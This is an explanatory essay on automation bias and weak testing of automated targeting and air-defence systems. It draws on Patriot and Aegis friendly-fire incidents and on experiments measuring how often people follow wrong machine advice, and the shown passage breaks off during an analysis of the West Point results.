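# Automation Bias and Weak Testing of Advanced AI in Military Use

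## What automation bias is and what military testing is for

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation. It has since become a concern for armed forces, whose officers and intelligence analysts increasingly work with software that finds and ranks possible targets.

In an invented example of automation bias, an analyst is watching drone video of a road at night. The software labels a truck as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 91%. A strike aircraft will stay in range for another six minutes. A photograph from the previous afternoon, which the analyst could open in two clicks, shows the same truck carrying irrigation pipe. She has opened such photographs many times, and they have nearly always confirmed the software's label. This time she passes the truck on as a target without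 opening the photograph.

### Two kinds of error, and some neighbouring ideas

The analyst made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alert. If a real launcher had stood under a tarpaulin and the software had drawn no box, she might have scrolled past it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a real example. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

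The key word in the definition of automation bias is "warrants". Suppose the software identifies launchers correctly 94 times in 100 and an unaided analyst manages 80. If she has no second source and no time, she should follow the software, and her reliance is justified even though she will be wrong six times in 100. So a wrong strike does not by itself prove automation bias. One also has to know how accurate the software was in those conditions and what else the person could have checked. The invented case counts as automation bias because a photograph was available and went unopened.

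Ideally, users have what researchers call calibrated trust, meaning that their reliance on a system matches its accuracy in the current conditions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes appropriate reliance as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise. Users cannot meet that standard literally, because they do not know in advance which answers are wrong. They can, however, learn where the system tends to fail and check its answers more carefully there.

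Complacency is closer to automation bias. It usually means monitoring the automation too little, whereas someone with automation bias can pay full attention, see the conflicting photograph and still accept the machine's output. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction hardly matters for omission errors, since the person who misses the launcher was not looking.

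Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that it is too simple to treat aversion and automation bias as two ends of one scale. Nobody can over-trust a system and be averse to it at the same time, but a person can do neither and use it well. Reducing automation bias therefore need not push people into aversion, although a clumsy attempt could.

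The same paper gives two reasons why aversion gets less attention. Current AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns, which makes over-trust the more visible worry. People also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Neither reason shows that aversion is less dangerous, since dismissing a correct missile warning is as dangerous for a crew as believing a false one.

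### What the early research found

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked together on flight automation with NASA, gave the standard account of automation bias in 1996. In their account, people use the machine's cue as what Kahn and colleagues still call a "heuristic replacement" for looking themselves. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and people keep using this one because it usually works. Mosier, Skitka and their collaborators found both kinds of error in professional pilots as well as students.

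In *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment that isolates the effect well. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a personal computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

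Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same events for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. A perfectly accurate gauge or map was on the same screen each time, so justified reliance on the aid cannot explain the result.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they tended to underestimate its accuracy. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average guess was about 82%. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that over-reliance depends as much on whether people feel responsible for checking as on how accurate they believe the aid is.

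Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others. This is awkward for anyone who wants a simple moral. The aid helped on average, and it also produced a cluster of mistakes exactly where it failed. The aided students' score almost matched the 88 events on which the aid itself was right, so the human check added very little on top. (These were undergraduates earning course credit, and nothing was at stake. How far soldiers behave the same way is a separate question.)

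Skitka's group then tried some remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member did not affect either type of error, and neither did telling people that they must verify each instruction or printing the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching students about the two types of error helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on omission errors.

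Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the field's vocabulary in a 1997 paper. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

They attributed disuse commonly to false alarms and to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how common the thing to be detected is. For example, a hypothetical warning system might catch nearly every hostile aircraft and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. If 10 aircraft in 10,000 are hostile, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. Because ten in eleven alarms are false, operators will learn to ignore the system.

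*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the evidence after the subject had spread to medicine, where software suggests diagnoses and prescriptions. Of the 13,821 papers searched, 74 met the review's criteria. Most of the research found that people performed better overall with such software, as in Skitka's experiment, but also made new errors that they often failed to recognise. The bias was affected by trust, confidence, experience with the task, workload, complexity and shortage of time. Possible ways to reduce it included training, stressing that the user is accountable, and having the software provide information instead of a recommendation.

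The evidence was thinner than the number of papers suggests. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), Goddard noted that relatively little was known about how inaccurate output specifically affects clinicians. Later reviews explained part of the mechanism. Romeo and Conti report that people overtrust a system more when its output is hard to verify and, paradoxically, when it is usually accurate.

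### Where the causes lie

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, locate the causes at three levels:

- **The user:** what a person knows about the technology, and how far they trust it and themselves. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails or calls.
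- **The technical design:** how the system presents information, what feedback it gives and how it fails. The brief compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.
- **The organisation:** the training, procedures and doctrine that tell people when to defer to the machine. Two organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

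Automation bias at the organisational level can do serious damage even without AI. The CSET brief cites the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because managers found it easier to believe that the sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

Time pressure, workload and stress can worsen or reduce automation bias, according to the brief, but they fall outside the three levels and the brief's scope. This is a gap for military purposes, because the six-minute window is the part of the invented case that a commander would recognise first.

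Researchers also differ somewhat in emphasis. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call automation bias primarily a matter of human factors and training, while Parasuraman and Riley's idea of abuse puts more of the responsibility on whoever built and bought the system. The second view seems the safer starting point for an investigator, if only because the operator is the easiest person to blame.

### What a human in the loop does and does not promise

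The analyst's software is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The definitions are distinct, but in practice the difference depends on what the person does. If an analyst approves every box within two seconds, the system works much like an autonomous weapon with a short delay.

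"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before it happens. This gives the person a chance to say no and usually makes clear whom to hold responsible afterwards, but the person may lack the time, information or inclination to disagree. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, says that the phrase "engenders a false sense of security".

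Kahn also argues that more human control is not always safer. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches closely. The example favours her argument, however, because a catapult launch, unlike picking out a launcher among farm trucks in wartime, is a narrow task that engineers can repeat and measure thousands of times.

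### What testing is for

People can match their reliance on a system to its accuracy only if they know how accurate it is. Measuring that accuracy is a large part of the purpose of test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to judge whether a system works and is safe.

In developmental testing, engineers check the system against its specification while they are still building it. For example, they might run the launcher detector on images it has never processed, or cut the data link to see whether the software recovers. In operational testing, ordinary users work with the system in realistic conditions. For the launcher detector, that would mean tired analysts, bad weather, decoys and a deadline.

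The two kinds of test can produce very different results. A detector might score 94% on clear daytime images and much lower on night video of a region its developers never sampled. A test of the software alone cannot reveal automation bias, because the bias arises when people use the software. An operational test can reveal it if the testers deliberately include cases where the machine is wrong and count how often people notice. Skitka's experiment was in effect a small test of this kind.

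The US Army has known since at least 2001 that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe et al., 2001), published by the Army Research Laboratory, started from that finding. Kahn is fairly optimistic that militaries can manage this problem better than companies can, because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, but militaries have this advantage only where they do the testing.

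Frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are harder to test. The same model can summarise an intercepted message and suggest a course of action. Testers of a launcher detector can at least list the kinds of image it will be given, but no list of inputs for a general-purpose model is ever complete, so a good result on one task is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on another.

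These models also answer in fluent, assured prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that such language makes automation bias more likely by conveying more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that had directly tested this. There is better evidence that the bias occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed it in their diagnostic reasoning. It is not yet known whether fluent prose makes the bias worse than a coloured box on a screen does.

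### How an error could spread beyond one strike

In war, a mistaken identification can harm people beyond the target if it escalates the conflict. Kahn warns that automation bias makes accidents and misjudgements more likely, which raises the risk of inadvertent escalation.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows through acts that nobody meant to be escalatory. One side might bomb a radar station to protect its own aircraft, without knowing that the radar also guards the enemy's nuclear missiles. The enemy could then mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear attack.

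Crisis stability is a condition in which rivals in a crisis have little reason to strike first or act in haste. It is high when each side believes that its forces would survive an attack, because each can then wait and check an alarming report. A false warning that an analyst passes on unchecked is most dangerous when stability is low because each side fears losing its forces if it waits.

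## Patriot and Aegis air-defence crews, 1988 to 2024

Air-defence crews face the same choice between waiting and acting, but they have only minutes or seconds to make it. They may die if they hold fire on an incoming missile, and they will probably kill the crew if they shoot at a friendly aircraft. Since the 1980s, computers have done much of this work in two American systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis, which does a similar job aboard warships. Both have mostly run on programmed rules rather than modern AI. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, argues that they are still the right place to start because AI weapons will also be software.

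### How Patriot came to run on automatic

Patriot's computer classifies each object the radar detects by its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query. A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer the query automatically, under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A person must authorise each launch in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

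*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes that Patriot inherited Safeguard's logic but operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and the computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another. His early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

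The Army changed its mind about automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was very pleased with the results, though outside scientists disputed how well Patriot had performed. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known hazards of automation in air defence and urged developers and trainers to be cautious with automatic mode, but without success.

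Patriot's deadliest failure in that war came when it did not stop a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It failed because a timing error in its software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they had not hurried it out because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The Scud killed far more people than Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 2003, which is a reason to doubt that crews should simply have been slower to fire that year.

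### Three incidents in eleven days

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew, on watch for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired and killed both men aboard, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

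The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory factors that the RAF's board of inquiry found. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send an encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them.

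So the crew did check before they fired, but the check could hardly have changed their minds. Silence in reply to an IFF query was already one of the features by which the computer recognised a hostile missile, which means that they were looking at the same evidence twice. Waiting would have been a better check. The board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. (Had the missile been real, waiting might have killed them.)

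It is unclear how long the crew had. The board put it at about a minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The board's figure seems safer because the board had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, though Hawley's team had read the American inquiry papers. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

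Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

The third incident killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, on 2 April. He was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles hit his jet near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns.

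By then Patriot crews had their own reasons to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent the war with a battery, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews' screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft. The Register (2004) published a recollection of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in on a crew and shouting "Don't shoot!"

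There are two accounts of how White died. In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery did too. The matching reports made the crews more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

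Hawley's 2017 account has no such order. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, readying a launcher was enough to fire it. The missile flew towards the false target, and its seeker found White's F/A-18.

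The accounts are partly consistent. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. That would explain why two batteries agreed. The same fault may have appeared on both their screens, even though their agreement looked like independent confirmation.

Central Command and Hawley disagree on whether anyone decided to fire, which affects what kind of error it was. If Central Command is right, the operators together made a plain commission error. If Hawley is right, the director wrongly believed the missile was real, but White died because the director did not know, or forgot, which mode the batteries were in. The precaution added after the Tornado shootdown had created a new way to launch by accident. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in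 flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What tests and exercises had already shown

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. With the Tornado and the F/A-18, that makes 11 US engagements, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. (The figure of 25% in *Machine Failing* also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot never fired.)

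The board attributed much of the problem to using Patriot in conditions it was not designed for. The designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, so the system ran largely automatically and crews learned to trust the software. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which those nine missiles arrived. This is the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley described. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones.

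The Army had reason to expect these problems. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. In a briefing that Government Executive obtained, the Army admitted that exercises and tests in the region had shown the same problem. It also warned that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said the first warnings came from joint tests in the early 1990s.

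According to Hawley's 2007 report, operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot's software misclassifying what it tracked, but developers never fully corrected this, and the information did not reach crew training or procedures. The Army's culture instead emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

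A more basic gap in the testing was that nobody checked whether operators could catch the software's mistakes, as everyone assumed they would. Testers treated the soldiers' performance as secondary and relied mostly on questionnaires to assess it, although operators new to a system often do not know what they are missing. Hawley also criticises his own profession. Human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for 20 years, but their reports never discussed how well a crew could supervise an automated system or mentioned the Vincennes, the most obvious precedent.

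*Machine Failing* focuses more on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors wrote a specification and built to it, and users tried the product near the end, when changing its basic design cost too much. Hawley had found that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

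Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, thought the crews showed automation bias and complained of their "absolute trust in automation". He also saw why staying alert was hard, describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also uses the term automation bias, but adds that the operators did what the Army had trained them to do. That seems right, at least for the crew that shot down the Tornado. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen, whereas this crew had no transponder signal, a poor radio link and perhaps a minute to decide. They made a commission error, but most of the unwarranted trust lay with the Army, which had test results that contradicted the training it wrote.

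A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told Hawley that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened". The forecast is impressive, and hindsight could not have shaped it because the paper came before the events. But Hawley says that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur much better than their number or timing.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its radar operators mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

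The Navy's inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The altitude readings showed an aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues therefore treat the shootdown as a case of bias against the automation. They also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes further than the inquiry's finding as *Machine Failing* reports it, because an accurate altitude reading is good evidence but does not amount to a recommendation to hold fire.

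The official investigators blamed human error, specifically "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event misread the evidence to fit it. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. On this account, the crew trusted their expectation over correct information from a machine, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

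The case is still an awkward fit, because there is little sign that the crew ever decided Aegis was wrong. The closest evidence is a Newsweek report, cited in *Machine Failing*, that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

Later researchers offered explanations that did not involve distrust. The Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, had pressed for such an indicator during development, to the point of screaming at his boss. Someone in the crew may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude.

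The crew may instead have trusted misleading information from Aegis, which would reverse the usual reading of the case and be closer to a commission error. Captain Kristen Dotterway gathered evidence that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, a number that a nearby American ship had entered, and had then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked for an update on 4474 would have got the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. The evidence does not settle which account is right. It does seem clear that the ship had the correct altitude and that the decision to fire was made without it.

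The tests of Aegis had been easy as well. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review based on interviews conducted before it. Engineers had tested Aegis on land, without firing missiles, using a version that differed from the one at sea. In the sea trials, crews could predict roughly when a threat would come, from where and of what type. Such trials are a poor measure of whether a crew can recognise an airliner during a gunfight. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

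### The Gettysburg

Another Aegis ship fired on the wrong aircraft 36 years later. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier the carrier's group had carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 that was coming in to land for one of those missiles and shot it down. Both aviators saw the weapon turn towards them and ejected in time. About a minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18 and missed by one or two plane lengths.

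The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF equipment had failed in several ways during the deployment, sometimes displaying old data and sometimes omitting a reply code. The sailors on watch did not know it was not working at the time. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that, by one account, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

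People elsewhere in the group had better information. A legal officer noticed that the supposed cruise missile had the blue markings of a friendly aircraft, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear the calls to stop. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports a statement in which the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

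Investigators held the captain responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, but accepted that he had lost his awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Navy officials also acknowledged that the IFF fault affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

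The case fits an omission error best, though loosely. The display did not mark the jets as friendly, nothing warned the watch that IFF was down, and the sailors missed the problem. It would also be a commission error if the software had labelled the jets as missiles, but the published accounts do not establish whether the software or a sailor did that. Several sailors told investigators that IFF failed often, so this was not blind faith in the equipment. Their general wariness was not much help, however, because they could not see that IFF was failing at that moment.

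### Does doctrine explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the equipment is so similar. Either system can leave identification to the crew, do it automatically, or also fire automatically unless someone intervenes. The two services chose differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and two people in a van ran each battery's engagements. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a single aircraft, even when the computer could do it alone, and their training stresses that they are responsible.

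The comparison does not show which approach is safer, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim that it does. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Aegis crews shot down an airliner in 1988 and a friendly jet in 2024. Even with equal opportunities for such mistakes, two incidents each would be statistically compatible with one service having a true rate more than ten times the other's. The opportunities were not equal, and nobody has published a count of them.

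Doctrine might still influence the kind of mistake a crew makes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label, as one would expect of people trained to trust the system, while the crew of the Vincennes, on the official account, held to a wrong belief of their own. But the Gettysburg does not fit this pattern, since the Navy's more sceptical approach did not protect its crew from bad equipment. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, suggests one reason. It warned that IFF might malfunction and told crews to send aircraft to look at a doubtful contact, but if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume it was an enemy. A crew taught to doubt the machine would then do much the same as one taught to trust it.

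Changes within the Army ought to be more informative, because the equipment stayed much the same. The first change, the standby order issued after the Tornado was shot down, did not prevent White's death. After he died, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But no more ballistic missiles came either, so the new rule was never really tested.

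In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a coordination centre modelled on the one aboard Aegis cruisers. Hawley's team found that mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The soldiers had not reached the required training standard beforehand, so nobody could say whether the Navy's approach or the soldiers' preparation had failed. The team nonetheless came under enormous pressure to support releasing the software. The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. To separate the effect of doctrine from that of training, researchers would have to show the same false track to comparable crews working under different rules.

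## Experiments on when people follow wrong advice from a machine

Experimenters can show many people the same aircraft, vary the advice that comes with it and count how often people accept wrong advice, whereas a real night at a Patriot battery can't be rerun under different rules. The experiments are less realistic, though, because most participants so far have been civilians or cadets looking at simple pictures, and their mistakes didn't kill anyone.

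### Identifying aircraft with a teammate's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

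Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Five practice rounds came first, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten scored rounds followed, five easier and then five harder, and each had three steps:

1. The participant saw an aircraft with some features partly or entirely hidden, and had either 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
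2. A supposed teammate offered an identification. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was "still undergoing testing".
3. The participant saw the first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

The advice could also be right or wrong, making eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The condition was random in each round, so the advice was right about half the time regardless of how the adviser was described.

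On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no better than guessing. Participants did not know that, and many of them did little better than guessing themselves. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. It is quite sensible for someone who is guessing to follow an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively.

Participants in this experiment changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. That figure includes changes for the better as well as for the worse, so a changed answer is not necessarily a case of automation bias. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

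### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate how much they know. To test their prediction, they gave each participant a background score between 0 and 1, which combined two quiz questions about AI with measures of familiarity and experience.

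With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest background score to 25% at intermediate scores, then fell to 16% at the highest.

The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. In the fitted equation, a background score of *b* shifts the log-odds of changing an answer by 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*². The equation gives about 16% only when *b* is 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At the highest scores people achieved, it gives about 19%, which is roughly the same as for complete novices. Very few participants scored that high. The average was 0.23, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow AI, but it included too few experts to show much about them.

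A smaller analysis in the same paper had a more encouraging result about knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn compared helpful changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, with harmful ones among participants who had done badly in practice. The helpful share rose from around 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. If that holds up, knowledge of AI helped people choose when to follow the machine's advice, and didn't just make them less willing to change their answers.

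### The repeat at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. 236 cadets completed the experiment. The researchers compared them with the 702 participants in the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

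| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

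The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, understate the problem because their denominator includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it nearly one time in five. The adjusted rates account for differences in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice score. They are a fair measure of commission errors because they cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

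Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI probably explain the difference, though they say that they cannot prove it. An obvious alternative is that the cadets were simply better at recognising aircraft. The adjustment for practice scores counts against this, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The same analysis is also awkward for the training explanation, because AI background did not predict who made errors either. (The analysis looked only for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a hump.)

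The two groups differed in other ways too. The public sample was 57% female and came from nine countries, while the cadets were 72% male and came from one institution. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time language models dominated news about AI. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on technological knowledge. That is true of recognising a tail shape, but less obviously true of deciding whether to believe an algorithm. Running the experiment on civilian students in 2025 would have settled the matter fairly cheaply.

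### Did they really reject good advice so often?

The last row of the table cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion would make algorithm aversion the bigger problem, even among future officers.

The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258. The paper counts 229 of these (89%) as rejections. But a cadet can reject right advice only if their own answer is wrong. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in at least 89% of those rounds, even though they had just got 77% of the practice pictures right.

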